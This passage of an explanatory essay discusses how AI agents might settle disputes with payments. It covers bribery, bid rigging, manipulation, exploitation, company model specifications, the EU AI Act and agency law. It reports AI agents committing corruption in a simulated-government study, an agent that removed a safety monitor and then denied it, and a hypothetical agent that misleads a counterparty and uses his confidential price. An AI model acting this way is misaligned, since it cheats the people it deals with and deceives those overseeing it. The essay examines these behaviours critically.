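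A second dispute involved a broker that did owe its client loyalty. Expert Tooling, a manufacturer, used the broker to negotiate its electricity contracts and sometimes to enter into them on its behalf. According to the UK Supreme Court's summary, the manufacturer paid the broker nothing, and the supplier, Engie, paid a commission that it only partly disclosed. After the car loan judgment, the two companies agreed that the manufacturer's appeal should succeed, according to Legal Futures' *Supreme Court boosts consumer firms eyeing business energy claims*. The manufacturer received judgment for the full commission, as Wilberforce Chambers reported in *Supreme Court allows appeal in Expert Tooling and Automation Ltd v Engie* (2026). The Law Gazette points out that Engie had conceded the broker's duty of loyalty, an advantage later claimants may lack because the duty is now harder to establish.

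None of these disputes involved software, but the distinction carries over. An AI representative can't keep money for itself, so a rebate to Ben's assistant would go to the company that deployed it. Suppose that company takes €5 from Ana's agent whenever the assistant persuades a user to give up a slot. The company resembles the electricity broker if it sold Ben the assistant as a personal advocate, but looks more like the car dealer if it runs an open marketplace for bookings and visibly earns money from both sides. Ana's agent usually can't see Ben's contract with the company, so it should offer the whole sum to Ben, or tell him about the €5 and get his agreement before paying it.

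A commission can be unfair without being a bribe. One of the three customers, Marcus Johnson, still won his case under a separate law on unfair credit agreements. His dealer had received a commission of £1,650.95, which the UK Supreme Court calculated as 55% of the total he was paying for credit. The documents also gave the false impression that the dealer had chosen freely from a panel of lenders, when one lender had the right of first refusal. The court awarded Johnson the commission with interest. In October 2025 the British financial regulator proposed an industry-wide compensation scheme for agreements made between 2007 and 2024, as RPC reports in *The boundaries of bribery*.

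### Should the decision rest on its merits?

Consent can make an otherwise improper payment acceptable only if somebody has the authority to give it. Ben can release his assistant from its duty to him, and the workshop can let its manager accept tips. But the two sides in a lawsuit cannot authorize the judge to take money from one of them, because the judge's impartiality also protects everyone who will rely on that court later. The same is true for witnesses, examiners and safety inspectors.

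Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about who broke the workshop's lathe, and a committee of members will decide who pays for the repair. Farah saw what happened, but she would miss a shift worth €70 if she came to the hearing. Ana can offer to replace the €70, as long as Farah gets it whatever she says. If the money depends on Farah blaming Ben, or on Ana winning, it is a bribe. This is true even if Ben did break the lathe, because the committee needs a witness who has no stake in its decision. It would be better still if the committee reimbursed the witnesses on both sides.

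The same sum paid to the same person can be compensation or a bribe, and the condition attached to it usually shows which. An agent can test an offer by writing down what the recipient must do to keep the money. If Farah must miss a shift, the money compensates her for a loss, but if she must say that Ben did it, the money is a bribe, because she should decide whether to say that on other grounds.

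Payments for speed are harder to classify. Drake distinguishes a bribe from a grease payment, which encourages an official to do a routine job sooner. If a customs officer ought to release a shipment anyway, an importer who pays him to release it today is asking him to do his duty. But the payment makes other people in the queue wait longer, and it gives the officer a reason to work slowly until someone pays. American law on bribing foreign officials has an exception for some grease payments, but the UK's *Bribery Act* has none. An agent that books travel or ships goods across borders should not make grease payments on its own initiative. An official express fee is different because the institution sets the price and keeps the money.

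Sometimes the person with the duty demands the payment. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026), a study of moral judgements by AI models, includes the story of a customs official who tells a small importer that there is a problem with the paperwork. Clearing it officially will take weeks and seriously damage the business, but cash would resolve it immediately. If the official invented the problem, this is closer to extortion, which means taking money by threat, and the importer may be a victim who wants nothing improper. Whether paying could ever be justified is disputed, and Griffiths and Crisp examine four attempted bribes in *Must bribery always be unethical?* to find out. An agent in the importer's position should report the demand to its principal rather than settle the question by paying.

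Small gifts can also add up to a bribe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one free hamburger usually doesn't corrupt a police officer, but that a steady supply to several officers might, if the restaurant owner intends to get round-the-clock protection and gets it. A deployer should therefore keep a running total of what all its agents give each recipient. If twelve agents each send the office manager a €15 voucher, he has received €180, even though no single voucher is conspicuous.

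### Why publicity is an unreliable test

A bribe does harm by giving someone an interest that conflicts with their duty, and secrecy matters because it prevents the person they serve from objecting. Many people judge a payment by asking whether they would mind if everyone found out about it. This quick test catches many bribes, since people who pay them usually want to hide them. An English judge wrote in 1899 that the "real evil" was the secrecy and not the money, but the Supreme Court warned in the car loan judgment against taking that remark literally.

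Some bribery continues even when everyone knows about it. The office manager could post a price list on his door and keep the money, and members who could not pay would still lose their slots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in public contracts. If officials ignore any firm that does not pay, even firms that dislike bribery will pay, and newcomers who hear about the practice learn only what they must pay.

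Some harmless payments also fail the test. Ben might sell his Friday because he is behind on his rent, or Ana might need it because she is going into hospital the week after. Neither would want the price and the reason posted on the noticeboard. Companies also settle honest disputes confidentially, for example to avoid revealing what a product costs them. An agent that insisted on publicity would expose people who had wronged nobody, and one that treated every request for privacy as a sign of guilt would refuse many good trades.

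A better test is to ask who is entitled to know about a payment. If Ben sells his own slot, the workshop may need to know who will use the machines, but not what Ana paid. If Ana's agent pays a fee to the company behind Ben's assistant, Ben needs to know the amount. If a payment restricts competition, customers and the authorities have an interest in it, even though neither party to it owes them personal loyalty.

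### Does an outsider bear the cost?

The tests so far check whether a recipient is betraying someone. But two parties can settle a dispute honestly, each with full authority over what they give up, and still harm a third party. In Coase's example, the farmer and the cattle owner both gained from their bargain and the harm affected no one else. That may not be true of other settlements, so an agent has to check each one for harm to third parties.

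The US Supreme Court dealt with the problem in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013). The drug company Solvay held a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and sued Actavis for infringement after Actavis developed a generic version. In the settlement, Actavis agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired, and Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19 million to $30 million a year for nine years. This was odd because Solvay was paying the company it had sued. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, said those services were worth little and that Solvay was really paying Actavis not to compete.

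The court illustrated the incentive with a hypothetical patent that earns its owner an extra $50 million a year by keeping competitors out and has ten years to run. If a challenger shows that the patent is invalid, the owner loses up to $500 million, much of which goes to customers through lower prices. If the two companies settle instead, they can keep prices high and share the $500 million. Both companies are then better off than if they had competed, while patients and their insurers pay the higher prices.

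The court held, by five votes to three, that such settlements can break competition law, but it didn't ban them outright. A payment may be justifiable if it roughly matches the legal costs that the settlement saves or buys services at a fair price. A large payment with no such explanation suggests that the patent owner doubts the patent and is paying to avoid having it tested. The companies could also have settled without a payment, by agreeing on an earlier date for the generic drug to go on sale.

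An agent can apply the same reasoning to smaller settlements. It should compare the payment with the time and fees the payer would otherwise spend on the dispute. If the payment is much larger, the payer is buying something else, and the agent needs to find out what. It should also ask who would have gained if the parties had not settled.

Auctions give the clearest examples. Suppose nobody has booked Friday and the workshop auctions it with a minimum price of €10. Ana is willing to pay up to €90 and Ben up to €60. The bidding stops at about €60, Ana wins, and she is €30 better off. Now suppose she pays Ben €20 to stay away. She wins at €10 and is €60 better off after paying him. Ben gains €20, and the workshop receives €50 less. Ana uses the slot in both cases, so the side payment creates no value and only moves money from the workshop to Ana and Ben.

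So Ana may pay Ben to give up a Friday he has booked, but not to stay out of the bidding for one the workshop is selling. The second payment would make them a bidding ring, a group of supposed competitors who agree in advance who will win.

Rings among sellers can also waste resources. The workshop might invite three sellers to bid to supply a new machine. The third has costs of €7,500 and would win with a bid of €8,000. The other two each have costs of €8,500 and would bid €10,000. They pay the third seller €700 not to bid, and one of them wins at €10,000.

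| | Competition | Ring | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third seller's gain | €500 | €700 | +€200 |
| Other two sellers' gain | €0 | €800 | +€800 |
| Price the workshop pays | €8,000 | €10,000 | −€2,000 for the workshop |

The sellers gain €1,000 and the workshop loses €2,000. The €1,000 difference is the extra cost of buying from a less efficient supplier. All three sellers agreed freely, and the third received more than it gave up, so the payment looks like good compensation to anyone who considers only the people in the conversation.

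Bid rigging is a crime under American law, even if the resulting prices are reasonable. A well-meaning agent could commit it by accident. If its principal tells it to avoid a costly bidding war, the obvious approach is to ask the other bidders what they would take to withdraw. A deployer should block payments and messages about price between rival bidders, because the agent may treat such talks as ordinary conflict resolution.

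### Six payments sorted

The table applies the four tests to six payments. It assumes that the workshop lets members transfer bookings and has no waiting list.

| Payment | Does the recipient own what they give up? | Do those owed a duty know and agree? | Should merits decide? | Does an outsider lose? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana pays Ben for his slot | Yes | Ben owes no duty here | No | No | Compensation |
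| Ana pays the office manager to reassign it | No | No | Yes, under the booking rules | Ben does | Bribe |
| Ana pays Farah as a witness | Her time, yes; her account of events, no | Nobody can waive the duty | Yes | Ben may | Compensation for lost wages; a bribe if it depends on what she says |
| A builder pays a neighbour to drop a planning objection | Her own comfort, yes | She owes none, unless she speaks for others | Yes, for the planners | Other residents may | Compensation, within limits |
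| Ana's agent pays a rebate to Ben's agent | No | Only if Ben knows the terms | Yes, on Ben's interests | Ben does | Bribe, unless Ben agrees |
| Two sellers pay a third not to bid | Yes | It owes the buyer no loyalty | No | The buyer does | Collusion |

The planning objection is the hardest case to classify. Suppose a builder's extension would take light from a neighbour's kitchen, a loss she values at €4,000. The builder would gain €10,000 and offers her €6,000. She has no duty to object, and the light is hers to give up, so the two can settle the loss of light between themselves.

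But her letter to the planners may also warn that the new foundations will block a drain and flood the street. In that case, the builder's €6,000 would buy her silence about a danger to other people. The planners should have that information when they decide. A proper agreement would let her withdraw her complaint about the light but leave her free to report the drain and answer the planners' questions truthfully. If she wrote as chair of the residents' association, the objection belongs to its members, and taking €6,000 for herself to withdraw it would be a bribe.

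A payment can pass all four tests and still be wrong for other reasons, for instance because the recipient was too desperate to refuse.

### Whether AI agents take bribes

No good experiment yet measures how often AI agents offer, accept or refuse bribes. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) comes closest. It simulated governments, with 21 to 28 AI agents in each run playing institutions such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank. The simulations used three stylised systems of government, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which differed in how far they concentrated power and who oversaw it. Another AI model then read the transcripts in segments and looked for corruption.

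A run counted as corrupt if at least one segment met the threshold in any of eight categories, including bribery, embezzlement, fraud and favouritism. The results combine these categories, so they contain no separate rate for bribes.

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Four small Qwen 3.5 models | 70–100% | 50–100% | 60–100% |

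Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru conclude that, except where a model fails almost every time, the system of government matters more than the choice of model. Their figures only weakly support this. GPT-5-mini did worst in the communist system and Claude in the federal one, so no system was consistently the riskiest. Within the communist system, those two models differed by 65 percentage points. Each figure also comes from only eight to twelve runs.

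The way of counting could also make the rates for whole runs too high, because one mistaken finding is enough to mark a run as corrupt. When people checked 200 segments, they agreed with 82% of the AI judge's findings of corruption, and the judge caught 74% of the segments they considered corrupt. The researchers infer that their rates are slightly too low, which may be right for single segments but not for runs. The judge's instructions also give, as an example of bribery, a line about fuel syndicates that bribe transport officers. An agent could write such a line while reporting events in the simulated country, without having paid or taken a bribe itself.

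The researchers also tried simple safeguards, including a charter that began "No bribes. Disclose conflicts." These helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures, which is a reason to enforce payment rules outside the model, in the software that releases the money. The study of moral judgements with the customs official does not remove the need for this enforcement, because a model that condemns a bribe in a story may still pay one when a task depends on it.

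A deployer can run a more direct test before giving an agent a budget. It could put the agent in the office manager's role, have another member offer €20 to move Ben's booking, and count how often the agent accepts. It could then reverse the roles, so that the agent works for Ana and the manager hints that he is open to offers. Some trials should include a legitimate payment, such as €70 to Ben, because an agent that refuses every payment would pass the bribery test but be no use for settling conflicts with compensation.

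## Telling a fair offer from manipulation or exploitation

Suppose Ana's agent knows that Ben would give up his Friday slot for €60. It offers him €61 and lets him think Ana can pay no more, and he accepts. The slot is his to sell, so the payment isn't a bribe, and he gains €1. But Ana gains €29, and Ben would probably be angry if he learned how the agent chose the price.

### Offers, threats and the baseline

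A threat makes someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer makes them better off if they accept. Both definitions need a baseline for comparison. In his essay *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick used the expected course of events, where "expected" can mean what usually happens or what morality requires. Suppose an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This looks like an offer compared with an ordinary day, but like a threat compared with the slave's right not to be beaten at all. Nozick thought that when the two baselines differ, the one the recipient prefers should count, which makes this a threat.

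The noise dispute between Nadia and Tom can take the same form. Nadia might offer to end her band's rehearsals at ten, when the building's quiet hours begin, if Tom pays her €50 a week. Tom would get quieter evenings than he is used to, but he would be paying for something the rules already give him. Nadia's agent should not make that offer.

Sometimes people disagree about the baseline. Suppose Ana has driven Ben's timber to the workshop every week for a year, free of charge. Her agent now writes that she will keep doing this if he lets her have Friday. Ben sees this as a threat because he will lose his deliveries if he refuses, but Ana sees it as an offer because the deliveries were a favour she can stop at any time.

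Nozick's rule favours Ben, because he prefers the course of events in which the deliveries continue. Alan Wertheimer's *Coercion* (1987) favours Ana. Wertheimer judged a proposal by what the recipient has a right to and whether the recipient has an acceptable alternative. Ana is entitled to stop driving, so she isn't threatening Ben unless she promised him the deliveries when he joined. Critics object that this makes coercion depend on a prior argument about rights, and Ana and Ben would have to argue about whether she made that promise.

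An agent can usually avoid the argument by dropping the condition. It can offer €70 for Friday without making the van part of the deal. If refusing would leave Ben worse off than he would normally be, or than he has a right to be, the agent should treat the proposal as a threat.

It also matters who made the alternatives poor. In *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce if the person making it also keeps the recipient from a better alternative. Suppose the company behind Ana's agent runs the market for bookings and hides another member's bid of €80 from Ben. The agent's offer of €61 then looks attractive only because the company hid the higher bid.

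### What makes influence manipulative

One account of manipulation is that it bypasses a person's reason, as a subliminal message would. This doesn't fit the €61 offer well, because Ben reasons sensibly from the false belief that Ana can pay no more.

Robert Noggle's account covers that case. He argues that a manipulator tries to give someone a belief, desire or emotion that the manipulator regards as faulty. His account covers lies, invented deadlines and attempts to make Ben feel guilty when he has done nothing wrong. But it doesn't easily cover an agent that sends Ben twenty polite, truthful messages until he gives in to make them stop.

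Other philosophers therefore count some kinds of pressure as manipulation even when nobody deceives anyone. It is hard to say which kinds, because ordinary bargaining also involves pressure. If Ana's agent truthfully tells Ben that she will buy Farah's slot unless he answers by Thursday, he learns something useful about his options. Repeating the offer in twenty messages tells him nothing new and only makes it more tiresome to refuse.

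Most of these accounts assume that a manipulator intends something, which makes them hard to apply to software. A company might train an agent to close as many deals as possible, and the agent might learn that countdown clocks work, even though no one decided to rush people. Michael Klenk's *(Online) manipulation* (2022) avoids this problem by arguing that manipulators are careless about whether their methods help people see the reasons for a choice. A deployer can check for this carelessness by looking at which messages its agent sends and why they succeed.

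The political theorist Ruth Grant treats incentives as a form of power, so she does not assume that an offer is harmless just because people can refuse it. In *Strings Attached* (2011), she asks whether an incentive serves a legitimate purpose, whether the response is voluntary, and how the incentive affects the character of the people involved. She also distinguishes incentives from compensation, so only the part of Ana's payment that exceeds Ben's loss would count as an incentive.

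Ana's purpose is legitimate, but Ben's false belief about her limit means his response is not fully voluntary. The third question, about character, matters more for an agent that makes offers all day. One sale will not change Ben's character, but members who receive an offer for every small kindness may stop doing favours.

### Offers that are too high or too low

Research ethicists have debated for decades whether a payment can be too generous. The *Belmont Report* (1979), which shaped American rules on human experiments, warned against undue influence through an excessive or improper reward, since a large sum might lead people to accept risks they would otherwise refuse. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel replied that a payment is a problem only if it leads someone to accept a serious and unreasonable risk, so a high payment is just a good deal if a review board has already ruled out such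 risks.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger payments distort how people weigh an offer. Scott Halpern and colleagues (2021) randomly varied what they offered people to join two real clinical trials. In one, a trial of ways to stop smoking, 22% agreed with no payment, 36% for $200 and 47% for $500. They found no sign that the money made people less sensitive to risk, or that it mainly attracted the poor. But in *An Offer You Can't Refuse?* (2017), the economist Sandro Ambuehl offered people money to eat insects and let them first choose a video for or against doing so. Those offered more money were more likely to choose the favourable video.

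Both results can be right. People may weigh the risks they know about sensibly but look less hard for other risks, especially when nobody tells them about the risks the way researchers must in a clinical trial. An agent that makes a large offer should therefore include the drawbacks in the same message. In the workshop, that might mean reminding Ben that the next free Friday is six weeks away.

People who call a deal exploitative usually object that the price is too low. Wertheimer's *Exploitation* (1996) argues that a deal can be voluntary and help both sides while one of them still takes unfair advantage of the other. In a 1903 English case, a ship was dragging its anchors towards another vessel when a tug arrived. The tug's master demanded £1,000 "or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The rescue was worth far more than £1,000 to him, but the court cut the payment to £200.

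Wertheimer's benchmark is roughly the price in a competitive market, where nobody can profit from another person's special difficulty. If Friday slots usually sell for €75 and Ben sells his to Ana for €61 because his rent is due tonight, Ana has exploited him by this standard. But a single slot with one buyer may have no market price. Ruth Sample (2003) puts less weight on price and argues that people who exploit others fail to respect them, for instance by treating their need as an opportunity.

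A higher payment addresses the concern about exploitation but makes undue inducement more likely. If Ana wanted Ben to run a machine without its guard, offering him €20 would be exploitation, while offering €2,000 might tempt him to risk his hand. No amount in between is right, so the agent should not ask Ben to do it.

### Would a refusal leave a poor person worse off?

Suppose Farah also holds a Friday workshop slot, is behind on her rent, and would sell the slot for €30. If an agent refuses to deal with her because she is desperate, she keeps the slot but doesn't get money she needs for rent. Wertheimer's question applies here. If Ana would do nothing wrong by not buying a slot at all, how can it be worse for her to make a deal that helps them both?

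One answer is that duties can begin when people choose to deal with each other. Nobody has to hire a cleaner, but anyone who does must provide safe equipment, even if the cleaner would work without it. Ana also has more choices than paying Farah €31 or walking away. Farah's need is a reason to pay her more rather than exclude her, and Ana would still gain €20 if she paid €70, compared with €59 if she paid €31.

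The reply is stronger against a fixed minimum price. If the workshop sets a minimum of €70 and another member values Friday at €50, he cannot buy Farah's slot for €40, even though that sale would have left each of them €10 better off. A rule that protects poor sellers should therefore depend on how much the buyer stands to gain.

### What an agent can do that Ana could not

If Ana bargained for herself, she would have to guess the least Ben would accept. An agent may be able to work that out from his messages and purchases, or he may have told it in confidence. It can learn every other member's minimum in the same ways.

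Suppose Ana wants three different Fridays, each worth €90 to her. Ben, Farah and another member, Leo, hold one each. In the table, her agent either offers everyone €70 or pays each person €1 more than the least they would accept.

| | Minimum | Gain at €70 for everyone | Gain at tailored prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | €60 | €10 | €1 |
| Farah | €30 | €40 | €1 |
| Leo | €80 | No sale | €1 |
| Ana | | €40 | €97 |
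| Total | | €90 | €100 |

The tailored offers create €10 more value because Leo sells too. But Ana takes almost all of it, and Farah loses the most. The minimum Farah would accept is low because she needs cash, even if Friday matters as much to her as to Ben.

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra tested personalised prices in a field experiment with the recruitment site ZipRecruiter. Setting prices by algorithm for each business customer raised expected profits by 19% over the best single price. Customers as a group were worse off, although more than 60% of them paid less. That last result isn't reassuring about compensation, because personalised prices tend to be lower for customers who can't pay much, whereas the people who need money most tend to get the lowest offers when an agent buys consent.

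Agents may also argue better than people do. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz while a human or an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to persuade them of an answer. The model succeeded more often, even though the human persuaders could earn a bonus for success. It raised people's earnings when it argued for correct answers and lowered them when it argued for wrong ones. Much stronger models have appeared since. Nobody in the experiment negotiated a price, so it does not show how much an agent could talk Ben down.

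An agent can also choose its moment, such as the evening before Ben's rent is due, and ask repeatedly without effort. If each request has an independent 5% chance of making him give in, the chance that he gives in at least once in twenty requests is 64%. A person in Ana's position would feel embarrassed long before the twentieth message. For an agent, the deployer has to set a limit that counts requests from all its agents together.

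### The €61 offer

Ben could object to how the agent learned his minimum, to what it let him believe, or to how little he received.

If Ben had pinned up a note saying "Friday slot, €60", Ana's agent could use the figure freely. It could also guess his minimum from how he bargains, as any human negotiator would. If he told a mediator the figure in confidence, the mediator should keep it from Ana's agent and use it only to check whether a deal is possible, not to pick the lowest price he would accept. The same applies if he told his own assistant and one company runs both that assistant and Ana's agent. Using his late rent payments or private messages is a less clear case, but he didn't reveal those to bargain either, so an agent should not use them.

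Human negotiators often mislead each other about their limits. The American Bar Association's rules forbid lawyers from making false statements of material fact, but under a comment to those rules, claims about what settlement a party would accept ordinarily don't count as such statements. In *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?* (1968), Albert Carr compared business to poker, where everyone expects bluffing. If Ben's agent may bluff and Ana's may not, Ana will sometimes pay more.

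That defence depends on Ben knowing that he is in a negotiation where bluffing is expected, as it is in poker. A member who gets a friendly message from a booking assistant may well believe what it says. Ana's agent can also protect her €90 limit without deceiving him, by saying, "I don't discuss how high Ana would go." It has to give this answer every time it is asked, because if it refuses only when she could pay more, Ben can infer from the refusal that she could.

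A literally true statement can mislead Ben just as badly. Ana could authorise only €61 at first so that her agent could write, "That's all I'm allowed to offer." If she would approve €80 a minute later, the agent has still misled Ben about his choices.

The low price is the weakest of the three objections. If Ana's agent had guessed €61 and said nothing misleading, and Ben had been under no special pressure, €61 would have been a stingy but legitimate opening offer, and he could have asked for €80. Instead, the agent used his secret to decide how low to go, and the false impression stopped him from asking for more. Compared with an even split at €75, he lost €14. An agent that did this in a thousand similar trades would move €14,000 from one side to the other.

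### What Anthropic, OpenAI and the EU require

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its general-purpose Claude models to behave, tells Claude to basically never deceive anyone it interacts with, so the rule protects Ben even when Claude works for Ana. The rule also covers false impressions created through technically true statements or selective framing, which would rule out the trick with the €61 authorisation. But Claude may openly decline to answer, so it can keep Ana's limit private.

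Anthropic also forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's reason. Claude may appeal to someone's self-interest only when this is accurate and relevant, as an honest offer of €70 would be. Anthropic considers any influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing a sign that something has gone wrong. Unlike the publicity test for bribes, this test doesn't require anyone to reveal a price. Anthropic says some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so a deployer should check whether it is using one of them.

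OpenAI's counterpart is its Model Spec, which it reorganised in October 2026 around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one value is human agency, or strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Another is care for the circumstances of everyone affected, which would include Ben.

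OpenAI also sets red lines in its *Model Spec* (2025), where it says it will not allow its models to be used to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found these lines unchanged. He also quotes a new passage against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An agent could break that rule with good intentions, for example by deciding that Ben works too hard and steering him into selling his Friday.

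OpenAI asks for what it calls contextual integrity in handling private information. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes the example of a user who once told the model she was pregnant. The model must not reveal this when it later drafts a message to her colleagues. By the same principle, a message to Ana's agent should not mention Ben's €60.

Ben's protection is weaker where Ana's instructions conflict with his interests. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) reports that a model needs explicit and specific permission for side effects that harm other people beyond what social norms allow. But OpenAI has moved this principle from the highest level of authority, which nobody can override, to a level that users can override. So Ana might be able to permit harm to Ben if no higher rule forbids it. Mowshowitz's main criticism is that many of the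 new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. One difficult case is how hard a model may bargain against someone it doesn't work for.

Both documents describe the behaviour the companies want. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) notes that a week earlier OpenAI had reported an agent that removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. A deployer should test its agent's offers rather than rely on either document.

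Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, is law. Its two bans on manipulation and exploitation have applied since February 2025, and neither requires intent to cause harm. The first covers AI systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques materially distort people's behaviour. The techniques must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if this materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

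The €61 offer probably falls outside both bans, because losing €14 is not a significant harm. An agent that found tenants in debt and frightened them into giving up their leases for €500 would be much more likely to break the law. Since the Act does not prohibit most small deceptions, a deployer needs stricter rules of its own.

### Four tests for an offer

An agent should be able to answer all four questions before it sends an offer. The last column shows how Ana's agent could fix its offer to Ben.

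| Test | Question | The €61 offer | A better offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Does the recipient have any false belief that the agent caused or is relying on? | Ben thinks Ana can pay no more | The agent says that it will not discuss her limit |
| Pressure | Would a refusal cost the recipient anything except the deal? | Not if the agent asks once; yes if it keeps asking or invents a deadline | One message, one reminder and a real deadline |
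| Alternatives | Can the recipient afford to refuse, and has anyone hidden a better option? | Ben may need the money tonight or not know of other buyers | The agent mentions any rival bids it knows of and does not lower the price because he is short of cash |
| Private information | Would the offer be the same if the agent had never learned the recipient's secrets? | No, it is €1 above the minimum he disclosed in confidence | The agent bases the price on Ana's instructions and what similar slots have sold for |

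A deployer can run the last test by giving the agent the same negotiation many times and changing only Ben's confidential minimum, from €60 to €30 or €75. If the average offer rises and falls with that number, the agent is using Ben's secret against him, even if its messages never mention it. Telling the model to ignore the figure may not be enough, so it is safer to keep the figure out of the files that Ana's agent can read.

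## Setting the agent's authority over money

Even an honest, well-priced offer to Ben that involves no bribe can cause trouble if Ana never agreed to spend the €70. An agent has authority when it has permission to act for someone in a way that binds them. The deployer should decide how much authority an agent has before the agent sends its first offer, because Ben may rely on whatever it promises.

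A mandate records what the agent may offer, to whom, up to what sum and with whose approval.

### Five levels of authority

The table sorts authority by what the agent can do and whose money it can commit.

| Level | Who must consent | Cap and approval | What to log | What the parties can undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggest that the parties pay each other | Both parties, to the agent's help | No money moves | The suggestion and the replies | They can ignore the suggestion |
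| 2. Carry offers | Ana, to each offer; Ben, to the deal | Ana approves every sum | Exact wording, time and expiry | Ana can withdraw an offer until Ben accepts |
| 3. Commit a principal's money | Ana, to the mandate; Ben, to the deal | A cap per payment and in total; Ana approves anything higher | The mandate, every offer, the acceptance and the receipt | The payment, until the booking changes |
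| 4. Commit the deployer's money | A named manager, to the rules; Ben, to the deal | A set sum for each kind of case and a daily total; the manager approves exceptions | The facts the agent checked and the rule it applied | Very little once Ben has relied on a promise |
| 5. Manage a common fund | The contributors, to the rules; Ben, to giving up his slot | Caps per payment, per recipient and per month; two members approve large sums | An account that every contributor can read | A wrong payment, on appeal, if the recipient still has the money |

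The limits on an agent's spending should depend less on the sum than on how many people a mistake can hurt. Ana can let her agent spend €500 of her own money without consulting anyone, but an agent that spends €70 from a common fund needs rules that the contributors have accepted.

When the agent carries an offer at this level, it should pass on the exact sum and conditions, and show the person making the offer any rewording before sending it. If Ana writes "I can pay €70" and her agent tells Ben that she is keen and flexible, it has changed her offer.

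At the third level, the user's mandate should cap the total of payments and open offers as well as each payment, and the agent should make only one binding offer at a time. Suppose Ana needs one Friday this month, and her agent offers Ben, Farah and Leo €70 each for three different Fridays. If all three accept, she owes €210.

An agent that spends the deployer's money also works for the deployer. Suppose a workshop books Ben and another customer into the same slot, and its agent offers Ben €40 to drop his complaint. The agent is then bargaining against Ben, even if he thinks it is there to help him. It should tell him whose money it is offering and who it is acting for.

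The common fund from the earlier example held fourteen contributions of €5, so a single €70 payment to Ben would empty it. A fund manager needs a payment cap well below the balance and a separate bank account so nobody confuses the members' money with the deployer's. The ledger can show that the fund paid Ben €70 for a Friday without revealing why he needed the money.

### When an agent's promise binds its principal

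American law on acting for others comes mostly from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised it in 2006 in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which courts often follow. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's definition of agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so.

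An agent has **actual authority** to do what it reasonably believes its principal wants, judging by what the principal has communicated to it. If Ana writes "Get me Friday for up to €70", her agent has actual authority to pay €70 but not €71. But she hasn't said whether the €70 includes a €3 transaction fee, or whether the agent may also offer Ben her Monday.

Kolt discusses a much larger gap. A user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, but does not say which methods are off limits or when the agent should ask permission. Riedl and Desai (2025) point out in *AI Agents and the Law* that lawyers and computer scientists both recognise the problem of incomplete instructions and have both developed ways to keep an agent to what its principal wants.

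An agent has **apparent authority** when something the principal said or did leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent has authority. If Ana tells Ben, "My agent handles my bookings, so deal with it," and the agent then promises him €85, she may owe him €85 even if she had privately told the agent to offer no more than €70. But a stranger's bot that claims to speak for Ana cannot bind her, because she did nothing to make Ben believe it.

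A private cap is therefore weak protection, but if Ana revealed it, Ben would learn how much he can ask for. She can avoid the problem by telling him at the start that no offer binds her until he receives a confirmation from the payment system. The system can reject any offer above €70 without showing him that figure.

A principal can also approve an unauthorised deal afterwards, which lawyers call **ratification**. If Ana learns that her agent has promised €85 and she uses the slot anyway, a court may decide that she has accepted the price. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* (2026) raises the same possibility for companies whose AI agents negotiate contracts. Ratification normally requires the principal to know the important facts, so the agent should report the full price at once, and Ana should object promptly if it is too high.

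All these rules were developed for human agents, and software does not fit the definition of an agent. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can't Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an AI wallet cannot own property or owe damages under American law, so a court has to hold a user, developer or operator responsible. As of October 2025, courts had not yet applied the common law of agency to autonomous AI systems, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025).

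This uncertainty could hurt Ana. A principal can sometimes escape a deal by showing that a human agent exceeded its authority, but Ana would find that harder to argue about a tool she switched on herself. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* describes an alternative in which the customer is the principal and the company that provides the AI is the legal agent. That company could then be liable to Ana if her assistant spent more than she allowed. Until courts choose between these views, a deployer's contract with Ana should state who pays if the assistant breaches its mandate.

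### Moffatt v. Air Canada and what has changed since

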